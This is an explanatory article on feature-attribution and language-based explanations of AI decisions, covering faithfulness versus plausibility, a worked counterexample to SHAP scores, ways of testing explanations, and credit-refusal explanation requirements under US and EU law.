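# Feature-attribution and language-based explanations of AI decisions: what they reveal and what they miss

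## What counts as an explanation of a decision, and how it can be checked

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output, such as a loan refusal or a flagged scan. This was fairly simple for MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, because it ran on rules its makers had written by hand and could list the ones behind a diagnosis. Most current systems contain no such rules. Their behaviour comes from training, so someone has to construct an explanation separately and then check whether it is true.

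A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm uses many examples to adjust the weights until the function's outputs are close to the right answers. A feature is one part of the model's input, such as an applicant's income, a pixel, a word or a sentence. The gradient for a feature is how fast the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays the same. If another £100 of debt lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 0.001, the gradient for debt is −0.001 per £100. A language model is a trained model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. It writes whole answers, including explanations of its own decisions, by adding each predicted token to the text and then predicting the next one.

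### One refused loan, explained two ways

Suppose a lender's model uses four features of an application: income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. For one applicant, the model outputs a 0.42 probability of repayment. The lender requires at least 0.50, so it refuses the loan. For an average applicant, the model outputs 0.70.

A feature attribution explains the refusal by giving each feature a score for this one output. Here the scores might be −0.18 for debt, −0.07 for the short time in the job, −0.05 for income and +0.02 for postcode. To get the debt score, an analyst runs the model on the real application, runs it again with the debt reset to the average, and subtracts the second output from the first: 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18. The method measures each feature's effect against a baseline, here the average applicant, and a different baseline would give different scores. In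 this simplified example the four scores add up to the whole gap between 0.42 and 0.70. With most real models, scores obtained one feature at a time would not add up to the whole gap, because features interact.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes other ways to compute such scores. Gradient methods start from how steeply the model's output changes with each feature. LIME fits a simple model to the large model's outputs near one input and takes the scores from the simple model. Shapley methods average a feature's effect over the combinations of other features that might already be present. The scores appear as a heatmap over a photograph or as highlighted words in a text.

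An explanation can also be written in words. Suppose the lender gives the same application, as text, to a language model, which refuses it and outputs the explanation that the applicant already has too much debt and has been in the job for only a year. This is a self-explanation, because the system that made the decision also generated the reasons. It can express things that a row of scores cannot, such as a comparison of debt with income. But a defined procedure produces the scores, even if it is a poor one, and no comparable procedure links the written reasons to the model's computation.

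In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, and the reasoning can affect the answer because each new token depends on the text before it. A post-hoc rationale comes after the answer, so it can at best describe what produced it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that it does even this reliably, because a language model generates its reasons by the same process as its answer, with no inside information about that process. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, citing experiments in which a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. Reasoning written before the answer can also be inaccurate. As Sun notes, a coherent chain of thought may still be a justification for an answer that other factors produced.

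Some explanations written in prose take their content from feature-attribution scores. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put the highest-scoring sentences and tokens from an attribution method into a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences"). They also gave the selected features to a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to write one concise sentence and add nothing. Both versions read as ordinary prose, but they carry over any mistake in the scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model rewriting the scores may add mistakes of its own by over-interpreting them, omitting some or inventing causes.

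### Faithfulness and plausibility

The most important distinction for judging these explanations is between plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often confused the two or did not make clear which one they were testing. In their example of the harm this can cause, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing but false explanation of it, and takes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

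Either property can occur without the other, as four versions of the refused loan show.

| | Convincing to the applicant | Unconvincing to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | High debt drove the refusal, and the stated reason is high debt. | Typing in capital letters drove the refusal, and the stated reason is the capitals. |
| Unfaithful | Postcode drove the refusal, but the stated reason is high debt. | Postcode drove the refusal, but the stated reason is the applicant's middle initial. |

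*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives extreme examples of explanations that have only one of two properties, faithfulness to the model and plausibility to people. A copy of every weight in the model would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. A researcher could also ask people how they would make the decision themselves, then present their reasons as the model's. That explanation would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

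An explanation can look odd, as with the capital letters, either because the model really does use an odd feature or because the explanation is wrong. Lyu and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell which from the oddness alone. A reader who dismisses every odd explanation will dismiss the ones that would have exposed a bad model. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a diagnosis full of technical terms may convince a patient, while a doctor spots the flaw in it.

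Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are just as wary of treating better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would not reflect how the model worked.

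The same paper argues against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Critics can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and the many they had found by 2020 did little to establish which methods were good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

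Whether an explanation is good enough depends on its use. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off £5,000 would change the outcome needs an explanation that is correct about the effect of debt for figures close to her own. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood needs one that is correct about the effect of postcode across thousands of applications. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks that an explanation be consistent either with the model or with the specific behaviour it targets. It adds that consistency is not sufficient, since a correct explanation can be too coarse to help anyone. Researchers seldom state the purpose of an explanation. *Position* used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11%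 contained any formal definition of what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

### Finding out what drove the decision

To catch an unfaithful explanation, a researcher needs independent knowledge of what the model did. This is usually called "ground truth", a term for which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate two meanings. It can mean the facts behind the data (perhaps borrowers default because they lose their jobs) or the facts about the model (which may have relied on postcode instead). An explanation that cites postcode would then be wrong about why borrowers default but still faithful, because faithfulness concerns only the model. Researchers can learn what a model used by working through a small model by hand, by planting a cause, or by changing the input and observing the output.

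The most certain way to check an explanation is to work out the right answer by hand. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks for testing attribution methods, choosing the weights themselves so that each network shows one known kind of behaviour. In one network, a categorical input determines the weight on a numerical input. They compare this to a credit score in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is old or young. If salary counts three times as much for old clients as for young ones, that is the entire mechanism, and any attribution must be consistent with it. How much of the score to credit to age is a further question, because age affects the score only by changing the weight on salary. The weakness of this approach is that the networks are small. Lyu and colleagues class such tests as sanity checks. Failing one counts seriously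 against a method, but a method that passes may still go wrong on a large trained model.

Researchers can test attribution methods on models too big to compute by hand by planting a cause in the data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, proposed modifying a dataset so that the right attribution is known in advance. Lyu and colleagues give an example with film reviews. The researcher first reassigns the labels at random, so that nothing in the text predicts them, and then changes every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. A model that beats chance on the altered reviews must be using the articles, so an attribution method that highlights "wonderful" has failed. The labels must be random because, where the original clues still work, a model may learn those or some mixture, and the planted cause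 is then only a guess about what the model uses. Lee and colleagues raise this objection against benchmarks that derive the right attribution from the data and then test it on an imperfectly trained model.

Researchers can also plant a cause in a single input, such as a hint at the answer in an exam question. If adding the hint changes the answer, the hint mattered. An explanation that omits the hint is harder to judge, because it may be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that the measured rate of faithful explanations rose steadily for one type of hint as they sampled more chains of thought per question, but barely changed for two other types.

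Researchers can check an explanation by changing the input, which requires neither a small model nor a doctored dataset. Mayne and colleagues give the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. If a language model diagnoses heart disease in one and not in the other, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers apply the same logic inside a network by overwriting the activity of one component with its value from a different input and seeing whether the output changes.

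This evidence is direct, but it can miss causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses overdetermination, where two causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone who has a past bankruptcy or earns under £15,000. If an applicant has both problems, fixing only one doesn't change the refusal, so an analyst who changes one feature at a time will conclude that neither mattered.

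Removing a feature can also make it seem more important than it is. Something has to replace the feature, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments that deleted up to 90% of the input features from images, starting with those an attribution method had ranked highest. Classifiers retrained on what remained still reached decent accuracy, which suggests that some of the damage in earlier deletion tests came from the strangeness of the images. However, a retrained classifier is no longer the model that needed explaining.

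Language models are noisier. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, deleting a comma can change the output, the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs, and a model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence, so researchers need repeated runs and many altered inputs.

Even a clean result shows only that a feature mattered, not how the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models with the same outputs must reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through quite different steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that several distinct explanations can fit the same record of inputs and outputs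 equally well.

### Predicting other answers

One can assess an explanation without examining the model's mechanism by measuring simulatability, which is how much the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers. The observer may be a person or another model. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an application and the lender's decision, then predicts the decision on an altered application, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictions improve, the explanation carried information about the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also describes forward simulation, in which the observer predicts the output for the same input that the explanation accompanies.

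Mayne and colleagues treat the improvement as a measure of faithfulness, because they hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes it as a measure of usefulness, not of fidelity to the model's internals. The test has a clear advantage over asking people to rate explanations, since users' ratings in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) did not predict how much an explanation helped. But a false explanation can also produce good predictions. If indebted applicants mostly live in the postcodes that the lender's model marks down, an explanation that attributes refusals to debt will predict most of them correctly. Only applications from indebted people in favoured postcodes, or debt-free people in marked-down ones, will reveal the error.

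## A two-feature model in which the deciding feature scores zero

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use a two-feature model, small enough to work through by hand, to argue against SHAP scores, the best-known feature attributions. For their chosen input, one feature completely determines the output, yet its SHAP score is zero. SHAP attributes the output entirely to the other feature, which could have taken either value without changing the output.

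Each feature in the model is either 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. Suppose the output is an online shop's delivery charge in pounds. Feature 1 records whether the customer is a member, and feature 2 records whether the order is bulky.

| Member? | Bulky order? | Delivery charge |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −£0.50 (a credit) |
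| No | Yes | £1.50 |
| Yes | No | £1.00 |
| Yes | Yes | £1.00 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), a member with a bulky order, who pays £1.

### Working out the SHAP scores

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Let the players join one at a time, in some order, and record how much the winnings change as each one joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. As a formula, the value for player i is

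φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of players, v(S) is what a set S of players wins without the others, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out player i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S come before i.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so SHAP defines v(S) by holding the features in S at their real values and averaging the output over the values the other features might have had. Létoffé and colleagues treat all combinations of values as equally likely, which gives four averages for the shop.

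| Held at its real value | Possible charges | Average, v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −£0.50, £1.50, £1, £1 | £0.75 |
| Membership | £1, £1 | £1.00 |
| Bulky order | £1.50, £1 | £1.25 |
| Both | £1 | £1.00 |

Two features can be added in two sequences, so each sequence counts for half. If membership comes first, the average rises by 25p, from £0.75 to £1. If membership comes after the bulky order, the average falls by 25p, from £1.25 to £1. The mean of these changes is zero, so membership scores 0. If the bulky order comes first, the average rises by 50p, from £0.75 to £1.25. If it comes after membership, the average stays at £1. The mean of 50p and zero is 25p, so the bulky order scores 1/4.

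Membership scores zero because its two effects cancel. When the analyst knows nothing else about the customer, learning that they are a member raises the expected charge, since non-members pay 50p on average. When the analyst already knows that the order is bulky, learning of the membership lowers the expected charge, since a non-member would pay £1.50. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of Shapley values for single predictions: a feature can influence a decision and still score zero or close to it, because its contributions to different sets of features offset each other.

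### What settled the charge

The shop's rule is short enough to read, and under it this customer's membership determines the price. Létoffé and colleagues make that precise with two definitions from logic. An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Here membership alone guarantees £1. The bulky order alone does not, because a non-member with a bulky order pays £1.50. Both features together also guarantee £1, but the bulky order can be removed from that set, so membership is the only abductive explanation.

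A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values you can change to get a different output. Here that set is again just membership, because leaving the scheme raises the charge from £1 to £1.50, while shrinking the order doesn't change it. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. By this definition, the SHAP scores for the shop are the wrong way round, with zero for membership, which is relevant, and 25p for order size, which is irrelevant.

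The size of the mistake has no limit. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a talk from July 2026, Marques-Silva replaced the two non-member outputs with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α is any nonzero number. Feature 1 always scores 0 and feature 2 always scores α. The shop example has α = 1/4. With α = 100, a non-member would get a credit of £599 for a small order and pay £201 for a bulky one. The explanation of a £1 charge would then give the bulky order a score of £100, even though its bulk had no effect on that charge. Létoffé and colleagues also give a version with continuous features and a continuous output, so the problem does not depend on yes-or-no inputs or sudden jumps.

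### Does the zero mislead?

Létoffé and colleagues say that scores like these mislead their users, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Part of this criticism is true by definition, because they call a score misleading when it disagrees with their definition of relevance. It takes a further argument to show that readers of SHAP scores want to know about relevance.

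The usual reply is that SHAP scores explain why this customer paid more than average. Lundberg and Lee designed them to have local accuracy, which means that the scores plus the average output must equal the actual output. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) sets out this property in full. The average charge is 75p and this customer pays £1, so the scores have to add up to 25p, and they do. Bulky orders cost more on average than small ones (£1.25 against 25p), so it is reasonable for the bulky order to get a positive score.

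Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, report that people had raised a version of this objection against their earlier papers, suggesting that attributions and sufficient reasons might be different, unrelated measures of importance. They answer that a zero for a feature "of paramount importance" would mislead under any meaning of the scores they can imagine. They also hold SHAP's supporters to a 2010 claim by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who had applied Shapley values to models before SHAP existed. The claim was that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

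Shapley's mathematics guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes v(S). The bulky order does change it, from £0.75 to £1.25, when membership is unknown, so the example is consistent with the theorem. But it breaks that promise as an ordinary reader would understand the word "influence", because this customer's charge would have been the same with any order.

Other defenders appeal to SHAP's record. In a 2025 paper quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik concede that SHAP has limitations but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues rightly respond that popularity cannot establish rigour. The citations also have no bearing on the worked example. Sheh takes a more useful position in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*,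 a set of slides for US insurance regulators. Sheh describes SHAP as one way to estimate, under various assumptions, how much each value contributed to one output, and warns against using an explanation technique that does not match the application's requirements.

The reply about averages is correct, but the scores are a strange explanation even of why someone paid more than average. Another member, with a small order, also pays £1 under the same rule, 25p above average, but the same calculation now gives membership +50p and order size −25p. The two members' explanations differ only because of what the shop would have charged non-members. A customer who reads "membership: 0" could also reasonably conclude that leaving the scheme would cost nothing, when it would add 50p to this delivery.

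### How common the problem is

The deciding feature scores exactly zero only by coincidence. If 80% of orders were bulky instead of half, with membership still split evenly, membership would score −15p and the bulky order +10p. Membership would then have the larger score, ignoring the sign, but the irrelevant feature would still not score zero. Marques-Silva counted how often such problems occur across all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no output. Each function has 16 inputs, which gives 1,048,576 cases. A relevant feature scored zero while an irrelevant one did not in 5,728 cases, or about one in 180. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one, again ignoring signs, in 105,184 cases, or about one in ten.

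Huang and Marques-Silva looked for the same reversal in two published decision trees, which reach an output through a series of simple tests. They found it in 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7%) to a tree that diagnoses meningitis, and in 82 of the 486 (16.8%) to a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. In one case, the first tree diagnosed meningitis in a patient over five years old who lived in a rural area and had no vomiting or petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age and area together guaranteed the diagnosis, as did age and the lack of vomiting. The lack of petechiae was irrelevant, yet its score (−0.143) was larger in magnitude than the scores for area and vomiting (0.045 each).

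This case shows the disagreement in a more natural setting than the shop. Petechiae alone are enough for this tree to diagnose the disease, so their absence lowers the average output and gets a negative score. But the tree would have given this patient the same diagnosis with or without them. The percentages treat every combination of symptoms as equally likely, including combinations that a doctor may never see. They therefore measure how common the reversal is among possible inputs to these trees, which could be quite different from how often it would affect a real patient.

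### Scoring by sufficiency instead

Marques-Silva attributes this problem to v(S), the averaging step, and not to Shapley's rule. On this view, one can replace v(S) and keep the rest of the formula. Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score that sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output, and to 0 otherwise.

For the shop, fixing nothing or only the bulky order does not guarantee a charge of £1, so v is 0 in both cases. Fixing membership guarantees it, alone or with the bulky order, so v is 1 in both cases. Membership raises v from 0 to 1 whether it is fixed first or second, so its corrected score is 1. The bulky order never changes v, so its corrected score is 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) prove more generally, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

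The 2024 paper also tries a compromise that still takes averages, but replaces the charge with a 1 for every input that gets the same output as the customer and a 0 for every input that doesn't. The four values of v for the shop are then 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1, so membership scores 1/2 and the bulky order scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues built this into the SHAP software and tested it on six small decision trees, using all 16 or 24 possible inputs to each. The ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, and the modified version never did. The compromise cannot help with models whose only outputs are 0 and 1, because for them it amounts to the original averaging.

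The corrected scores lose information that SHAP scores contain. They ignore the size of the output, so in the shop with the £599 credit they would still be 1 and 0. They can also be much less informative when many features each add a little. Suppose another shop charges £10 for express delivery and 10p for gift wrap, and a customer who chose both pays £10.10. Neither choice alone guarantees exactly £10.10, so the corrected score is 1/2 for each. If all combinations are equally likely, SHAP gives express delivery £5 and gift wrap 5p, which most people would find a far better account of the bill.

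Létoffé and colleagues allow for this by treating two outputs as the same if they are within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 20p, express delivery is sufficient and the corrected scores become 1 and 0. But the choice of tolerance can determine the scores. In the original shop, a tolerance of 50p makes £1.50 count as the same as £1, so the bulky order is sufficient too, and the two features score 1/2 each. The 2024 paper gives 0.5 as its tolerance for this model, although its worked results need a smaller one. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by requiring the outputs to be equal.

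The 2026 paper also compares SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on eleven datasets. It scores their agreement on the five highest-ranked features from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), with most weight on the top few. Mean agreement was 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.37 for census records and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, which is too strong for the irises but fair for several of the larger datasets. The comparison shows that the choice of score matters in practice, but not which score is better, because it uses the corrected one as the standard.

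### The cost of an exact score

Two features required four averages, and every additional feature doubles the number. Thirty features require more than a billion averages, each over many inputs, so the SHAP software estimates the scores. One method draws sets of features at random instead of using them all. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the resulting estimates can vary so much that they are not faithful to the true Shapley values. Another method uses Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which van Batenburg proves in full, that Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted regression. The software can then run the model with various sets of features present, fit a simple additive formula to the outputs, and take the scores from it.

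Exact corrected scores are no easier to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved in 2024 that computing them is NP-hard for some families of models that have a fast exact method for ordinary SHAP scores, so no fast exact method is known for the corrected scores in those families. The nuSHAP program also relies on sampling. With the settings used in the experiments, its estimate was guaranteed to be within 0.0015 of the true score with a probability of at least 98.5%.

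That guarantee doesn't rule out wrong scores, because for complex models nuSHAP uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features is sufficient. If the shop's sample contained no non-member with a bulky order, every bulky order in it would cost £1. The bulky order would then appear sufficient, and both features would wrongly score 1/2 even though the sampling guarantee still held.

### Which average to use

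So far every combination of features has been equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each distribution that could fill in the absent features. This distribution is SHAP's baseline. When features are correlated, the analyst must also choose between what *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the observational and interventional variants. The observational variant averages only over cases that share the known values, so learning one feature also gives the analyst information about the others. The interventional variant fills in the absent features from the data as a whole, regardless of the known values.

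Suppose half of the shop's customers are members who always place bulky orders, and the other half are non-members who never do. The pricing rule stays the same.

| Held at its real value | Observational average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0.25 | £0.25 |
| Membership | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Bulky order | £1.00 | £1.25 |
| Both | £1.00 | £1.00 |

The two variants differ only in the value they assign when just the bulky order is known. The observational variant treats every customer with a bulky order as a member, who pays £1. The interventional variant treats half of them as non-members, who pay £1.50, although no non-member has a bulky order. The observational scores are 37.5p for each feature, and the interventional scores are 25p for membership and 50p for the bulky order. Membership no longer scores zero in either variant, though the model and the customer are unchanged.

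The interventional variant has the same weakness as deletion tests, because it feeds the model unrealistic inputs. The observational variant can credit a feature that the model never uses. If the shop charged members £1 and everyone else nothing, whatever they ordered, the observational scores for a member would be 25p for membership and 25p for the bulky order, because the two go together. The interventional scores would be 50p for membership and 0 for the bulky order.

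Near-duplicate features cause similar problems. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, give the example of a dataset that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The second column adds no information, yet many attribution methods treat the two as separate features and divide the importance between them arbitrarily. A reader who looks at only one column could underestimate how much temperature matters.

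The choice of average could change the result of an audit of a lender's model. If postcode is closely correlated with income, postcode can get a substantial observational score even if the model uses only income, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses postcode. The interventional score for postcode would be zero, which would correctly reflect the model's inputs but would not show that refusals were concentrated in certain neighbourhoods.

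## A refused loan: the reasons given and the changes that would help

A refused applicant usually wants to know why the lender said no and what to change before applying again. An accurate reason for the refusal can be useless for deciding what to change. If the lender gives income as a reason, the applicant will probably assume that earning more would help, but with some models it would make approval less likely.

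### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved in too recently, so a lender can comply without giving any advice.

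The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2022), confirmed in a press release that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan even if they rely on complex algorithms. The bureau set out this position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so a lender that uses them must be able to check their accuracy. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from the checklist on its sample forms unless those reasons accurately and specifically identify the real ones.

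The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, but lenders no longer have the circulars' guidance on how to do so when they use complex models.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it could be acceptable to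 explain how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is much closer to what an applicant needs to plan a new application.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right could help an applicant whose refusal a loan officer signed. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

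It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect for a loan applicant. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, which kept that date. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which the National Law Review says include credit assessment. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 has no practical effect on loans until then. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in service before that date unless their design later changes significantly, so the right may never apply to some existing credit models.

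### Which reasons reach the notice

Regulation B does not prescribe one way to select the principal reasons, but its commentary describes two acceptable methods for a credit-scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. These two baselines can lead to different top reasons for the same applicant.

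| | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average for all applicants | 35 | 40 |
| Average for applicants who only just passed | 28 | 42 |

This applicant is 15 points short on debt and 10 short on time in the job compared with all applicants, so debt is the main reason. Compared with those who only just passed, the shortfalls are 8 and 12, so time in the job becomes the main reason. With only two features, the lender could list both. With thirty, the choice of comparison group could keep a reason off the notice because, according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

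Attribution methods for more complex models leave even more room for disagreement. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets, including one of German credit applications. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two methods have in common. If one method's top three are debt, income and postcode, and another's are debt, time in job and age, their feature agreement is one third. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign.

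Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagreed, and that data scientists settled the conflicts with rough rules, such as favouring a method they already knew or the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the most plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful to the model. However, the methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since each may correctly measure something different.

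### A positive score for income

Suppose a lender of small loans uses a neural network to give each applicant an approval score from 0 to 1, and requires at least 0.85. Few high earners apply for loans this small, and those in the training data often failed to repay. One applicant earns £60,000 and scores 0.80, so the lender refuses the loan. If only this applicant's income changed, the score would rise steadily from 0 at zero income to 1.0 at £40,000, then fall by 0.01 for every further £1,000.

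To explain the score, an analyst chooses the same application with zero income as the baseline. Only income differs, so it receives the whole difference in output, 0.80 − 0 = +0.80. Raising income to £65,000 would lower the score to 0.75, while reducing it to £55,000 would raise the score to 0.85 and get the loan approved. However, the applicant would naturally take the positive attribution as a sign that higher income helps, and try to earn more.

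Other choices give quite different numbers for the same applicant and model.

| What the analyst computes | Result for income |
|---|---|
| Difference from the score at zero income | +0.80 |
| Difference from the score at £30,000 | +0.05 |
| Difference from the score at £40,000 | −0.20 |
| Gradient at £60,000 | −0.01 per extra £1,000 |

All four are correct. The three differences compare the applicant with someone else, and only the gradient describes what would happen if this applicant's income changed slightly. Even the gradient would mislead someone planning a big change, because the score falls again below £40,000.

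Researchers do make this mistake. In a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues wanted to know which eligibility rules a trial could drop without changing its measured effect on survival. They concluded that a rule with a Shapley value near zero had made no difference to that effect. A near-zero value does not guarantee this, as the shop member's delivery charge showed.

### The impossibility theorem

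Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole class of methods. Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, so the scores for the p features add up to the gap between the output and the baseline average:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here f is the model, x is the input to explain, φⱼ is the score for feature j, and E[f(X)] is the average output when X comes from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

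Together the two properties leave no choice about the score in such a model. It has to be

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

For the loan, income's attribution is the height of the income curve at the applicant's income, minus the curve's average height over the baseline. The applicant needs to know the curve's slope at that income, but the formula does not include it.

Suppose three lenders use different models that all give this applicant a score of 0.80. Model A is the one above. Model B's score rises in a straight line from 0 at zero income through 0.80 at £60,000. Model C matches model A from £40,000 upwards, but gives a score of 0.80 at zero income.

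| Model | Score at zero income | Effect of slightly more income at £60,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Lowers the score | +0.80 |
| B | 0 | Raises the score | +0.80 |
| C | 0.80 | Lowers the score | 0 |

The attribution is the same for A and B, which call for opposite advice, and different for A and C, which call for the same advice. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct such models for any combination of attribution and behaviour near the input. They choose the curve's shape close to the applicant's income, then adjust it at incomes further away until its average over the baseline produces the attribution they want.

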